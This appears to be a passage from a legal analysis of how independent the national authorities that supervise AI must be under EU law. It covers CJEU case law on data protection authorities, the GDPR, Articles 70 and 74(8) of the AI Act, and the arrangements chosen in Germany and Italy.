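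When the Court ruled on 8 April 2014, less than six months of Jóri's original term remained, so the judgment was of little use to him. Hungary had argued that it could comply only by removing Péterfalvi, which would break the same rule again. The Court treated this as a separate question about how to carry out the judgment. It refused Hungary's request to declare that the ruling did not affect Péterfalvi's term, but it did not order Jóri's return either. In *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities*, a statement on the ruling, the Commission left it to Hungary to propose a remedy. A government willing to lose in court two years later can therefore still have the authority head it wants in the meantime.

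Peers places the case among several disputes over the rule of law in Hungary, including those over the independence of the central bank and the early retirement of judges. The Court did not refer to these disputes. Peers also thinks it no coincidence that the judgment came just after an election, which the government won, rather than just before it.

### How the GDPR turned the judgments into rules

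The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, eight days after its letter of formal notice to Hungary. In its explanatory memorandum, available from EU Monitor, the Commission wrote that the provisions on independence implemented the Court's case law, which at that time could only mean the German judgment. Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in 2016, after all three judgments, and four of its articles deal with the same issues.

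- Article 51 requires every member state to have at least one independent public authority for data protection.
- Article 52, besides its ban on outside influence, deals with the problems of the Austrian case. The authority chooses its own staff, who take direction only from its members, and the state must provide enough people, money and premises.
- Article 53 lets parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoint the members through a transparent procedure. A state may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job.
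- Article 54 requires each state to set out the appointment rules in law, including whether members can serve again. Terms must last at least four years.

The GDPR is stricter than the Court on two points. First, each authority must have a separate, public annual budget, although this may be part of the national budget. A line within a ministry's budget could still be lawful, provided the public can see how much the authority receives. Second, a supervisor's term must last at least four years. In the Hungarian case, the Court protected whatever term a state had chosen, so a state could have complied by appointing its supervisor for one year at a time and letting each term run in full.

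The GDPR only partly answers other questions. Article 53 does not list reorganisation as a ground for dismissal, but none of the four articles expressly covers abolishing an authority or merging it with another, so the Hungarian judgment is still needed. The articles also do not mention a minister's right to information, so the general ban on outside influence remains the test. They bar members from incompatible work but not from all other jobs, a weaker restriction than Mazák had contemplated. These rules apply to data protection authorities, and whether they also bind AI authorities depends on the AI Act.

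### What the three judgments forbid, allow and leave open

The table sorts the main points of the Austrian and Hungarian judgments, and of the CJEU's 2010 German judgment, by the four tests of independence. For data protection authorities, the GDPR has since settled some of the questions in the last column.

| Test | Forbidden | Allowed | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Government instructions on the authority's work; a head of government's unlimited right to information | A duty to report to parliament; laws that define the authority's powers | A narrower right to information, for example about closed cases |
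| Appointment and removal | Ending a term early outside the legal grounds, even through a reform | Appointment by parliament or the government; a new institutional model if the current head can serve the full term | The minimum length of a term; reappointment; members' other jobs |
| Staff and budget | A managing member or staff under the supervision of a government department | A budget that comes under a ministry | Civil servants who answer only to the authority; how much money is enough |
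| Review of decisions | A government's power to cancel or replace decisions | Review by the courts | Review by an independent appeal body that is not a court |

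## How much independence the AI Act requires of national authorities

The AI Act sets two standards of independence for national authorities. Article 70, which is short and loosely worded, applies to every national competent authority. Article 74(8) adds the stronger guarantees that the Court of Justice and the GDPR gave data protection authorities, but only for authorities that supervise certain uses of AI in policing, migration, courts and elections. Authorities that supervise other uses, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, do not automatically get those guarantees and may have only the weaker one in Article 70.

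### What Article 70 contains and leaves out

In the European Commission's current text, Article 70(1) requires national competent authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", with the stated aims of keeping their work objective and ensuring that the Act takes effect. Members of an authority must also refrain from anything incompatible with their duties. A state that observes these principles may give the work to one authority or several, to suit its administrative needs. *Recital 154*, the part of the preamble that explains the rule, repeats it almost word for word in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text and adds only a reference to confidentiality.

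Article 70 does not ban instructions or specify from whom the authorities must be independent. It has no rule on who appoints the head of an authority, for how long, or on what grounds a minister may dismiss them. It also does not prevent a minister from replacing an authority's decision. What the Article requires on three of the four tests of independence (instructions, appointment and removal, and review of decisions) therefore depends on how broadly one interprets the word "independently".

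The article is more detailed on staff and money. States must provide adequate funds, equipment and people, including enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. They must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which can make recommendations. But these duties don't determine who controls the authority. A ministry could meet the staffing requirement by lending the authority its own officials, who would still depend on the ministry for promotion. The Court objected to much the same arrangement in Austria's data protection authority.

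The omissions were probably deliberate. The duty to refrain from incompatible actions also appears, in nearly the same words, in *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which governs how police and criminal courts handle personal data. There it follows a requirement of complete independence and bans on instructions and on direct or indirect outside influence. Whoever drafted Article 70 seems to have used the mildest part of this model, or of the very similar GDPR, without the rest. The legislators could have added the missing requirements in 2026, but their amendment changed only the paragraph of Article 70 on guidance, which is mainly for smaller companies.

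### A phrase from product-safety law

The phrase "independently, impartially and without bias" is older than the AI Act. It appeared in Article 19(4) of *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), which set minimum requirements for how member states check products on sale. A 2019 regulation on market surveillance replaced that part of the 2008 regulation but kept the phrase. The AI Act then extended the 2019 regulation to AI by treating AI systems as products. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, a commentary on Article 74, explain that the authorities already in place under the 2019 regulation are also the default enforcers for AI.

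The 2008 regulation was meant to let goods move freely across the EU without endangering health, consumers or the environment. The independence discussed in its preamble is independence from commercial interests. States had to organise accreditation bodies, which confirm that testing laboratories are competent, so as to protect the "objectivity and impartiality" of their work and keep them out of the business of testing. The reference to objectivity in Article 70 of the AI Act resembles this passage. An accreditation body that also sold tests would have a reason to judge its competitors harshly or its own laboratory kindly. Separating the two activities removes that reason, but does not guard against a minister who wants to protect a manufacturer.

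Ministries and the agencies below them often carry out product surveillance themselves. If "independently" had always meant freedom from government, much of the EU's product-safety system would have been unlawful for years. This is a good reason to doubt that the legislators meant it that way, but it does not settle the question, because German ministries had also supervised data protection authorities for decades before the Court of Justice ruled against the practice in 2010. The 2019 regulation has had no comparable test. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no national court had asked the Court to interpret it.

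A standard designed for goods may also not suit AI. An inspector can often check an electric kettle against a technical standard that specifies how hot the handle may become, but an AI authority may have to decide whether hiring software discriminates, or whether a company has done enough to protect fundamental rights. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite a warning by Lilian Edwards that authorities used to product safety might take an "oversimplified view" of how AI systems work. Edwards was concerned about expertise, but independence is also a concern because the more a decision depends on judgement, the easier it is for an official to give in to pressure and still write a defensible explanation.

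Many AI authorities will have more independence than Article 70 requires because they already have another regulatory role. Existing product authorities normally supervise AI in products that EU safety law covers, and financial supervisors normally supervise AI that banks and insurers use in their services. Member states may choose other bodies in appropriate circumstances. Many have given AI tasks to telecoms regulators or data protection authorities, whose independence other EU laws protect.

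It is uncertain how far such borrowed independence extends. The EU's ban on instructing a telecoms regulator applies to its telecoms work, so national law might still allow a minister to instruct the same officials in an AI case. The head's protected term of office is harder to divide, since the minister cannot remove the head from the AI work alone. In *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities*, Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich (2017) asked a similar question about a Spanish regulator responsible for several industries, namely whether the strictest rules should govern the whole body or each division should follow its own. They noted that EU railway law applies its independence rules to the whole authority. Article 70 has no such provision, which leaves the matter to national law.

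### The stricter rule for police, migration, courts and elections

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have let member states choose between data protection authorities and the bodies that already oversaw their police or border agencies. In a joint opinion that June, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, criticised the limited role of those authorities in supervising biometric AI. They also recommended making the national authorities the supervisors for the whole Act. The legislators agreed only in part. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that Parliament and the Council removed the option of using police and border oversight bodies.

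Under the final Article 74(8), a state must choose a data protection authority or another authority that it designates under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680. The rule covers two groups of high-risk systems:

- biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions, if they serve law enforcement, border management, justice or democracy
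- all other systems that the Act lists as high-risk in law enforcement, in migration, asylum and border control, and in justice and democratic processes, such as software that assesses the reliability of evidence, helps officials examine visa applications or aims to influence how people vote

The four articles of the directive closely follow the GDPR's rules on instructions, staff, terms and dismissal, so a state cannot avoid the data protection standard by using a different body.

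The rule is stricter because the state itself uses the AI in most of these cases. An interior minister who has promised facial recognition at railway stations, for example, has an interest in what the supervisor concludes about it. The Court used the same reasoning in 2010, when it objected that governments might have a stake in the data processing they oversaw.

But Article 74(8) does not cover every case to which this reasoning applies. Software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits is also high-risk, but it falls under Article 70 alone. A mistake can leave a family without income, while the government may save money if the software is too strict. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou point out that outside the areas listed in Article 74(8), data protection authorities have only the powers that the Act gives to all bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as equality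 bodies. Article 74(8) also refers only to high-risk systems, so read literally, it does not cover the Act's outright bans, including the ban on predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. A state can give these cases to a fully independent authority, but the Act does not require it to.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou raise a further doubt, that data protection authorities "only" act as market surveillance authorities here and so might lack the independence that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires for data protection. The doubt has some basis, since the GDPR guarantees their independence in tasks under the GDPR, and checking an AI system is a task under another law. However, any other body that a state chooses must meet the data protection conditions for the same work. It would make little sense to protect that body better than the data protection authority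 it replaces, so the Court would probably extend complete independence to both.

Their concern about resources is harder to answer, because freedom from instructions is of limited use to an authority with no staff available to open a case. Data protection authorities already struggle to enforce the GDPR and have done little to enforce the police directive.

### The Digital Services Act and other comparisons

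EU law now requires complete independence outside data protection too. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires each member state to have a digital services coordinator, the national authority in charge of enforcing it. Article 50 requires coordinators to act with "complete independence", free of direct and indirect outside influence, and forbids them to seek or take instructions from any other public authority or private party. They must also have some autonomy in managing their budget. Courts may still review their decisions, and parliaments may require reports on their general activities. Article 50 is less detailed than the GDPR because it sets no minimum term for a coordinator's head and does not list grounds for dismissal.

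*A Look Ahead at EU Digital Regulation* (Jaursch, 2024), which compares how EU digital laws organise supervision, found that many of them require independent authorities but only a few require complete independence. Germany reorganised the bodies concerned because of the requirement for complete independence. Its federal data protection authority moved to the top tier of the federal administration, and the coordinator for the Digital Services Act became a separate unit within an existing agency.

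EU laws on other regulators differ in the protections they list. *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the current telecoms code, requires an open selection procedure and a term of at least three years. *Article 4 Independence*, part of a 2019 directive on competition authorities, bars the people who decide cases from taking government instructions. *National Regulatory Authorities*, a chapter of the 2009 gas directive, banned direct instructions but let governments issue general policy guidelines that did not touch the regulator's own tasks. The electricity rules were similar.

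| Law | Ban on instructions | Term and removal of the head | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 70 | None stated | No rule | Adequate resources |
| AI Act, Article 74(8) | From anybody | At least four years; removal only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions | Separate public budget |
| Digital Services Act, Article 50 | From any other public authority or any private party | No rule | Some autonomy in managing the budget |
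| Telecoms code (2018) | From any other body, though supervision under the national constitution remains possible | At least three years; removal only for no longer meeting conditions set in advance | Separate public budget |
| Energy directives (2009) | Direct instructions from any government or other entity | Five to seven years; removal only for misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions | Separate budget allocation |
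| Competition directive (2019) | From the government or any other entity | No minimum term; removal only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions | Freedom to spend the allocated budget |

The competition directive is a useful precedent because it filled a gap in EU legislation. In 2017, Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich wrote that there were no explicit EU rules on the independence of national competition authorities, although these authorities enforced EU law. In Poland, the prime minister could dismiss the head of the authority without restriction. The Commission thought minimum guarantees were necessary and planned a directive to create them, rather than relying on the idea that an authority with an important EU task must be independent anyway.

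### Does complete independence carry over?

There is still a serious argument that Article 70 requires more than it appears to. The 1995 data protection directive was just as brief. It required authorities to "act with complete independence" but contained no ban on instructions, no protected term and no rule about staff. The Court derived all three protections from that one sentence. The brevity of Article 70 therefore does not prove that the legislators wanted weak protection.

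Like the data protection directive, the AI Act is meant to protect people's rights without blocking free movement, in this case of AI systems, and its authorities have to weigh these aims against each other. Article 70 also requires objectivity and impartiality, which the Court in 2010 considered incompatible with government supervision. The same reasoning seems to apply when an AI authority investigates discrimination.

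The 2021 joint opinion points in the same direction, but it gives less support than it may seem to because it only recommended what the law should contain. The legislators accepted data protection authorities, or bodies with the same safeguards, for a limited group of systems and allowed other authorities for the rest. This suggests that they considered applying the same solution to all systems and decided against it.

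The structure of the AI Act is probably the best argument against carrying the standard over. If Article 70 already required complete independence, Article 74(8) would not need to refer to the conditions in the police directive. Legislators normally intend different rules in the same law to have different results. EU legislators also knew how to require complete independence in a law unrelated to data protection, having done so in the Digital Services Act less than two years earlier. In 2010, the Court relied on the word "complete", which is missing from Article 70.

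Critics of the transfer can also point out that Article 8(3) of the Charter and Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union require independent control of data protection, but neither has an equivalent for AI. This difference matters less for the meaning of Article 70 than it may seem. The Court based its 2010 ruling on the directive's wording and aims, and the Digital Services Act requires complete independence without a specific treaty provision calling for it. The AI Act also leaves data protection authorities in charge of personal data, so a completely independent authority still supervises AI systems that misuse such data.

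### How the Court treated other regulators

If the Court saw complete independence as a general standard for regulators, its rulings on telecoms, railways and energy should apply that standard. In each field, the regulator mattered to the EU and a government had some influence over it, but the Treaty and Charter provisions on data protection did not apply.

#### Telecoms: Spain's merged regulator

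In 2013 Spain merged its telecoms regulator with the authorities for competition, energy, post and other sectors. The government wanted to save money and regulate the industries more consistently. It dismissed the telecoms regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea, less than halfway through their six-year terms. It published the dismissal decrees on 15 October, with effect from 7 October. Both men challenged their dismissals in Spain's Supreme Court.

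A 2009 amendment gave the EU's telecoms directive a detailed rule on independence, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai* quotes in full. Regulators that set market rules in advance or settled disputes between companies could not take instructions from any other body. A state could dismiss their heads only if they no longer met conditions set in advance by national law. The directive still allowed supervision "in accordance with national constitutional law", an exception that the data protection directive did not have.

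The Supreme Court asked whether telecoms regulators needed the same independence as data protection authorities, and whether the Hungarian judgment on early dismissal applied to them. Advocate General Yves Bot saw no reason to treat the two kinds of authority differently, according to Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich. In the Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea's *Asunto C-424/15* (2016), the Spanish text of the judgment, the Court answered both questions together from the telecoms directive, without adopting this general view. Spain could merge the regulators, even during their members' terms, but it could not end those terms merely because of the merger unless it had rules protecting the members' independence. The risk of immediate dismissal could raise reasonable doubts about the regulator's neutrality.

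The outcome is close to that of the Hungarian case, where the head of an authority had also lost their post through a reform. However, the Court's account of the directive's history matters more for the AI Act. The 2002 version required regulators to be separate from telecoms companies and to use their powers impartially and transparently. The Court described its main aim as keeping regulation apart from the running of networks, and attributed the stronger protection against political pressure to the 2009 amendment. Article 70 resembles the 2002 version, so the telecoms case suggests that the Court would protect AI authorities to the same extent only if legislators added a similar protection to the AI Act.

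#### Railways: accident investigators in a Polish ministry

The 2004 directive on railway safety required each state to have a permanent body to investigate serious accidents. The body's organisation, legal structure and decisions had to be independent of railway companies, track managers and anyone else whose interests could conflict with its work. The directive did not include a general requirement of independence from the government. When the Commission announced in *Railway safety* that it was taking Poland to court, it complained that Polish law did not ensure an independent investigation.

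Poland's investigators belonged to the transport ministry, whose minister also controlled the state-owned company that managed the tracks. In June 2018 the Court ruled that Poland had not secured their independence. If a train derailed because of a badly maintained track, the investigators might have to blame a company their minister controlled. The problem was therefore the minister's double role, not simply that the investigators worked in a ministry.

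In that judgment the Court defined "independence" much as it had in 2010, but only in relation to the particular bodies from which the law requires it. This is a problem for Article 70, which names no such bodies. The authorities must at least be independent of those they supervise, or "impartially and without bias" would mean very little. These may include a ministry, because the AI Act also applies to public bodies that develop or use AI. So even the narrow reading of Article 70 can limit a government's influence when it is a party to the case.

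#### Energy: Slovakia and Germany

The energy cases show how much independence the Court requires when the legislation is detailed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-378/19* (2020) concerned a Slovak law that moved the power to appoint and dismiss the head of the energy regulator from the president to the government, and let ministry representatives take part in certain procedures before the regulator. The president challenged the law. The electricity directive required the regulator to be legally distinct from any other body, to decide autonomously and to have a head with a fixed, protected term.

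The Court held that neither change by itself broke the directive. A government may choose the regulator's head if it respects the protected term of office, and ministries may take part to defend the public interest if the regulator remains independent. A ministry can therefore argue for lower electricity prices, but it cannot make the regulator agree. This standard is less strict than the one in the Austrian data protection case, where the Chancellor's unlimited right to information was enough to breach the independence requirement.

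A 2021 ruling against Germany was much stricter. German law let the federal government issue ordinances on how the energy regulator should calculate charges for using power and gas networks, but the EU directives gave this task to the regulator. Germany relied on the principle of democracy, as it had in 2010, and lost again. The regulator must be independent of the national legislature as well as the government, according to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*. The judgment also affected other countries. The Dutch regulator, ACM, concluded in *Ruling of the EU Court of Justice has consequences* that it, and not the Dutch legislature, had to set certain energy rules.

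In this respect the energy regulator has more independence than a data protection authority, whose powers the legislature may define. This is because the energy legislation reserved decisions about network charges for the regulator and required it to decide independently of "any political body". The Court did not need a special treaty provision to reach this result, which weakens the constitutional argument against strong AI authorities. But the ruling also weakens the argument for applying the data protection standard to them, because the Court again relied on specific rules that Article 70 lacks.

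#### What this means for Article 70

Given these rulings, the Court is unlikely to read a requirement of complete independence into Article 70. It has protected regulators that have no special status in the treaties, sometimes very strongly, but each time it based the protection on the relevant legislation. A government can therefore probably defend keeping its AI authority inside a ministry, with no protected term for the authority's head.

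The Act is less clear on whether the government may instruct such an authority in individual cases. "Independently" should add something to "impartially and without bias", and its ordinary meaning includes freedom from instructions. On this reading, Article 70 requires only functional independence. The main argument against this reading is that the phrase comes from product-safety law, where ministries have long worked under the same wording.

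A narrower reading seems easier to defend at present. A minister breaches Article 70 by ordering officials to spare a company for political reasons, because the authority then no longer acts impartially, but merely having the power to give orders is probably lawful. The Court of Justice rejected this distinction for data protection authorities, where the risk of influence was enough to compromise independence. A company or complainant could test the narrower reading by challenging an authority's decision in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice what "independently" means.

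### A ministry department under both rules

Suppose a country makes its economy ministry's digital department the market surveillance authority for AI. The minister appoints the department's head, can remove them at any time and can give instructions on any case. Once the high-risk rules for recruitment apply, the department finds that a local company's hiring software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The department's officials want to order a correction.

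The minister could tell the department to wait because the company is about to decide where to build a new office. This instruction would probably breach Article 70, since the reason has nothing to do with the software. But nobody could challenge the instruction until a rejected applicant learned of it, and if the minister gave it by telephone, there would be little evidence.

Even if the minister says nothing, the new head may decide to wait if the previous head lost the job after a similar order against a large employer. Under the data protection standard, the minister's power to cause this "prior compliance" is itself unlawful. Under Article 70, the applicant would probably have to show that the department was actually biased, which is difficult if the file contains only a letter asking the company for more information.

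If the economy ministry uses the software to hire its own staff, however, the department would be checking its own employer, which is close to the position of the Polish accident investigators. The Court might find that the department cannot be impartial in this case even if the minister never contacts anyone. The state could solve this by giving the case to another authority, without changing the department's general status.

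If the police want to use facial recognition to find suspects in recorded video from railway stations, Article 74(8) applies and the country cannot use the department. The minister's powers to give instructions and to remove the head at will each break a condition. The department also lacks its own staff, a separate budget and a minimum term for its head.

If the minister promised not to interfere, the department would probably satisfy Article 70, even on the stricter reading that requires functional independence. It would not satisfy Article 74(8), because a superior who writes the head's appraisal can influence decisions without giving instructions, as the Austrian case showed. To comply with Article 74(8), the country would have to turn the department into a separate authority with its own staff and protected members, or assign supervision of the police system to its data protection authority.

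The AI Act allows the cheaper solution of splitting the work, with the department supervising hiring software and the data protection authority supervising police software. A suspect whom the software wrongly identifies could then complain to an authority that no minister can instruct, but wrongly rejected job applicants would have to complain to the minister's department.

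## How Germany, Italy and Spain set up their AI authorities

Germany has divided AI supervision much as the AI Act allows. A regulator supervised by a ministry checks hiring software, and a chamber that the law calls completely independent checks federal police software. Spain proposed a similar division in 2025, while Italy gave the main role to an agency that answers to the prime minister. In all three countries, the authority for ordinary high-risk systems is less independent of the government than EU law requires a data protection authority to be.

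Many governments were slow even to choose an authority. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which market surveillance authority would be their single point of contact. This figure comes from the European Parliament's research service, as reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states with both types of authority, but that count measures something different, because a government can name an authority without notifying the Commission. Germany's law came into force after both counts.

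### Germany: one main regulator and many exceptions

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, passed the implementing law on 11 June 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It came into force on 29 July, almost a year after the EU deadline. The final text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the market surveillance authority unless the law names another. The agency already regulates telecoms and energy networks, and its energy powers were at issue in the Court's 2021 judgment.

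The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a foundation that studies public policy, considered four existing bodies as candidates for Germany's AI authority because building a new one would have taken too long. They were the Federal Network Agency, the federal data protection commissioner, the Federal Cartel Office and the Federal Office for Information Security. The foundation concluded that the last two lacked the independence that the AI Act presupposes.

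Other authorities supervise some AI instead of the agency. Existing product authorities check AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, and the financial supervisor BaFin checks AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. Authorities chosen by the sixteen states (Länder) supervise AI in journalism and advertising by media companies, as well as AI that the Länder's own public bodies use. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, wanted the agency to cover regulated products too, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), but the final law left these products with the existing authorities.

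How much influence a ministry has therefore depends on who uses the software and for what.

| Example | Supervisor | The government's influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private employer screens job applicants | Federal Network Agency | The digital ministry supervises this part of the agency |
| The federal police use facial recognition | The agency's independent chamber | No instructions, but the ministry above the police may comment before the chamber acts |
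| A Land's police use the same software | An authority chosen by the Land | The authority must meet the same conditions as the chamber |
| A federal tax authority uses AI to assess taxes | Federal Network Agency | The finance ministry must agree to any enforcement and can end up with the case |

### The agency's ordinary work

For most high-risk systems, the agency works under the digital ministry. The government's bill, which the Bundestag published in March 2026, refers to the part of the agency that is under the ministry's *Fachaufsicht*, or supervision of the substance of its work. In 2010 the Court ruled that data protection authorities could not be under this kind of supervision. Article 70 of the AI Act probably allows such supervision of the agency's ordinary work, unless the ministry uses its power to favour a company.

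The ministry also pays for this work. In the bill, the government estimated that the agency would need 43 more posts and about €13.5 million a year for all its AI tasks, and planned to take the money from the digital ministry's section of the federal budget. Much of the sum is for computer systems, outside experts and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop AI under the agency's guidance. The government called its estimates uncertain and said it might have to adjust them.

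A shortage of staff could affect an authority's decisions even without an instruction from a minister. A company that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions must send the authority its plan, and if it hears nothing within 30 days, it has permission. The KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, praised this rule as a strong signal against delays. But the rule also means that an understaffed authority may approve tests without reviewing them.

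The agency has to promote AI as well as supervise it. It runs the sandbox, trains companies and can advise public bodies on whether a system counts as high-risk. The responsible ministry must first sign an agreement that covers the costs of this advice, including staff posts. If a ministry pays for advice on software that one of its offices wants to use, and the agency concludes that the software is not high-risk, the strict rules do not apply. To enforce them later, the agency would have to contradict its own advice. The law requires the agency to publish the main reasons for each opinion, so outsiders can at least check them.

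### The finance ministry's veto

The weakest point in the German law is probably the rule on federal tax authorities. If the Federal Network Agency has reason to believe that one of them is breaking the AI Act in its tax work, the agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers. It can set the ministry a reasonable deadline, but if they have not agreed by then, the ministry takes over responsibility for the case.

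The ministry can therefore win any disagreement with the agency. If the agency wants to stop a tax office from using faulty software, the ministry can object and simply wait until it becomes the supervisor. The same rule protects the pension institution for public employees.

In the bill published by the Bundestag, the government justified the rule by citing the special position of the federal tax administration in the German constitution. It added that the agency could still investigate without the ministry's agreement, and that a ministry in charge of a case would have to act independently, impartially and without bias. The freedom to investigate is useful because it should leave a record of what the agency found. But the ministry supervises the tax authorities, so it would be judging an administration it is responsible for, which is close to the minister's double role in the Polish railway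 case. Of all the German arrangements, this one seems most likely to breach Article 70, even if the article is read narrowly.

### The independent chamber

For the sensitive uses covered by Article 74(8), such as policing and migration, Germany created an AI market surveillance chamber inside the agency. Its members are the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority.

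The law protects the chamber in several ways:

- It acts "completely independently", is free of direct and indirect outside influence, and neither seeks nor takes instructions.
- It can use the agency's staff and equipment. While employees work for the chamber, they answer only to its members.
- It handles cases from start to finish, according to the government's explanation, so it can open an investigation itself.
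- It reports to the Bundestag every year.

The government modelled the chamber on the agency's existing ruling chambers. It had also considered making the whole agency completely independent or creating an independent department within it, but preferred the chamber as a balance between legal requirements and what was practical.

#### Why not the data protection authorities?

Germany's data protection authorities wanted this work. In a joint position paper in May 2024, they cited their independence and experience, and noted that the AI Act names data protection authorities for these uses. They already check how the police and immigration offices handle personal data, and the Court's rulings protect them from the ministries that oversee those bodies.

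The government gave several reasons for refusing in the bill published by the Bundestag. It said that dividing the work would leave companies and public bodies unsure whom to contact. It also feared that two authorities would interpret the Act differently, since data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. Finally, it said that AI specialists are scarce and that several authorities would compete for them.

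The last reason is the most convincing. An agency with 43 new posts cannot easily share its experts with another body, and a supervisor that does not understand the software will struggle to use its independence. The worry about divided responsibility is weaker, because the same law already divides supervision among financial, product, media and Land authorities. A focus on fundamental rights is also not an obvious weakness in a body that has to judge police use of facial recognition.

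The KI Bundesverband, an industry association, welcomed a specialised and organisationally independent supervisor because it expected consistent enforcement and more legal certainty for companies. *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2025), a comment on the first draft, called for independent and competent supervision of high-risk AI that public authorities use in sensitive areas, and for a compulsory register of AI in federal authorities.

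The data protection authorities kept an advisory role. They assess data protection questions in the sandbox, and market surveillance authorities must involve them in cases that affect their work. The bill set aside 4.6 posts for this at the federal commissioner's office. The data protection authorities can still enforce data protection law against the same software, so a police force may have to deal with both supervisors anyway.

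#### Is the chamber independent enough?

The chamber has the same legal protection from instructions as a data protection authority. However, before it acts against a public body, it must inform the authority above that body and give that authority a reasonable time to comment. The chamber can normally skip this step in urgent cases, but not if the body is a law enforcement authority. The interior ministry therefore always has a chance to defend the federal police before the chamber orders a change. The ministry can comment but can't decide the outcome, and the Court accepted a similar arrangement for Slovakia's energy regulator. The delay could still affect people whom faulty software is misidentifying.

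The EU conditions on appointment are harder to meet. The government argued that the federal president's role in appointing the agency's leaders satisfies them, because they allow appointment by a head of state. In practice the government selects the candidates, but the Court has accepted that too. The bigger problem is that the members have two roles. The agency's president may have to follow the digital ministry's instructions on hiring software, but must disregard the government's wishes on facial recognition at the border.

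This resembles the Austrian data protection case, in which the managing member still had a superior in the Chancellery. The German members are better protected, because they lead their agency, serve fixed terms and have no superior who appraises them for promotion. But they may want a second term, and the government supervises much of their other work. The Court has held since 2010 that the possibility of indirect influence is enough to breach the standard, so someone could plausibly challenge the chamber on this ground. Making the whole agency independent would have avoided the problem.

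The chamber's staffing and budget also bear on its independence. The German government considered it harmless to place an independent unit within an existing authority if nobody can instruct or supervise the unit. Austria argued much the same in 2012 and lost, because its authority's staff belonged to the Chancellery. The German rule that the chamber's employees answer only to its members removes most of this difficulty. But the EU conditions also require a separate public budget, and the German law only gives the chamber access to the agency's resources, so a minister who cannot interfere with the chamber's decisions could still cut the budget it depends on.

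The chamber is in a strong position on review because courts can overturn its decisions but ministries cannot. Its powers are limited, however. Courts, not the chamber, decide whether the police were right to use remote facial recognition in a particular case. No German authority can fine a public body under the AI Act, so the chamber has to rely on orders against the police. It also has no authority over the Länder, which employ most of Germany's police officers. Each Land must find its own supervisor that meets the same conditions, and the simplest choice may be a data protection authority, the option the federal government rejected.

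Another gap concerns who approves the bodies that test biometric systems before sale. Germany will eventually assign this task to an authority named under EU cybersecurity law. Until then, the Federal Office for Information Security does it, although the Bertelsmann Stiftung had found that the office lacked the necessary independence. The interior ministry, which is also responsible for the federal police, supervises the office.

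The law requires the government to evaluate the whole structure within 18 months and again within three years. The evaluations must cover resources, cooperation, bureaucracy and how well the system supports innovation, but they need not cover independence. The government must also ask companies, consumer groups and trade unions for their views.

### Italy: two agencies close to the prime minister

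Italy legislated ten months before Germany. Its Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, designates two existing agencies. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which helps public bodies adopt digital technology, is the notifying authority. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, and it can inspect and impose penalties. Financial supervisors, including the Bank of Italy, oversee AI in the financial sector.

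Both agencies are part of the government. Under the 2021 decree that created ACN, the prime minister appoints its director general and can remove them. The prime minister also directs national cybersecurity policy and determines how much money ACN needs before parliament votes on its budget. AgID's head is also appointed by the prime minister or a minister acting for the prime minister. ACN therefore has less protection on appointment, removal and funding than the German agency, whose leaders at least serve fixed terms that the government cannot end at will.

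In March 2024, before the government had presented its bill, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, wrote to parliament and the government that AI supervision needed an independent authority and that the Garante already was one. The Garante later asked to supervise AI used in policing, migration, justice and elections. In its November 2024 comments on the bill, the Commission reminded Italy that supervisors of these sensitive uses must be as independent as data protection authorities.

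Italy kept both agencies. The law preserves the Garante's powers over personal data but does not name it as a market surveillance authority. This answers only part of the objection. If police software misidentifies suspects, the Garante can act when the software misuses personal data, but another authority enforces the AI Act's rules on accuracy and human oversight. Article 74(8) does not allow ACN to be that authority, because the prime minister can remove its director and so has the influence the provision excludes. The law left many details to later government decrees, so Italy could correct this by giving the sensitive uses to the Garante without changing anything else.

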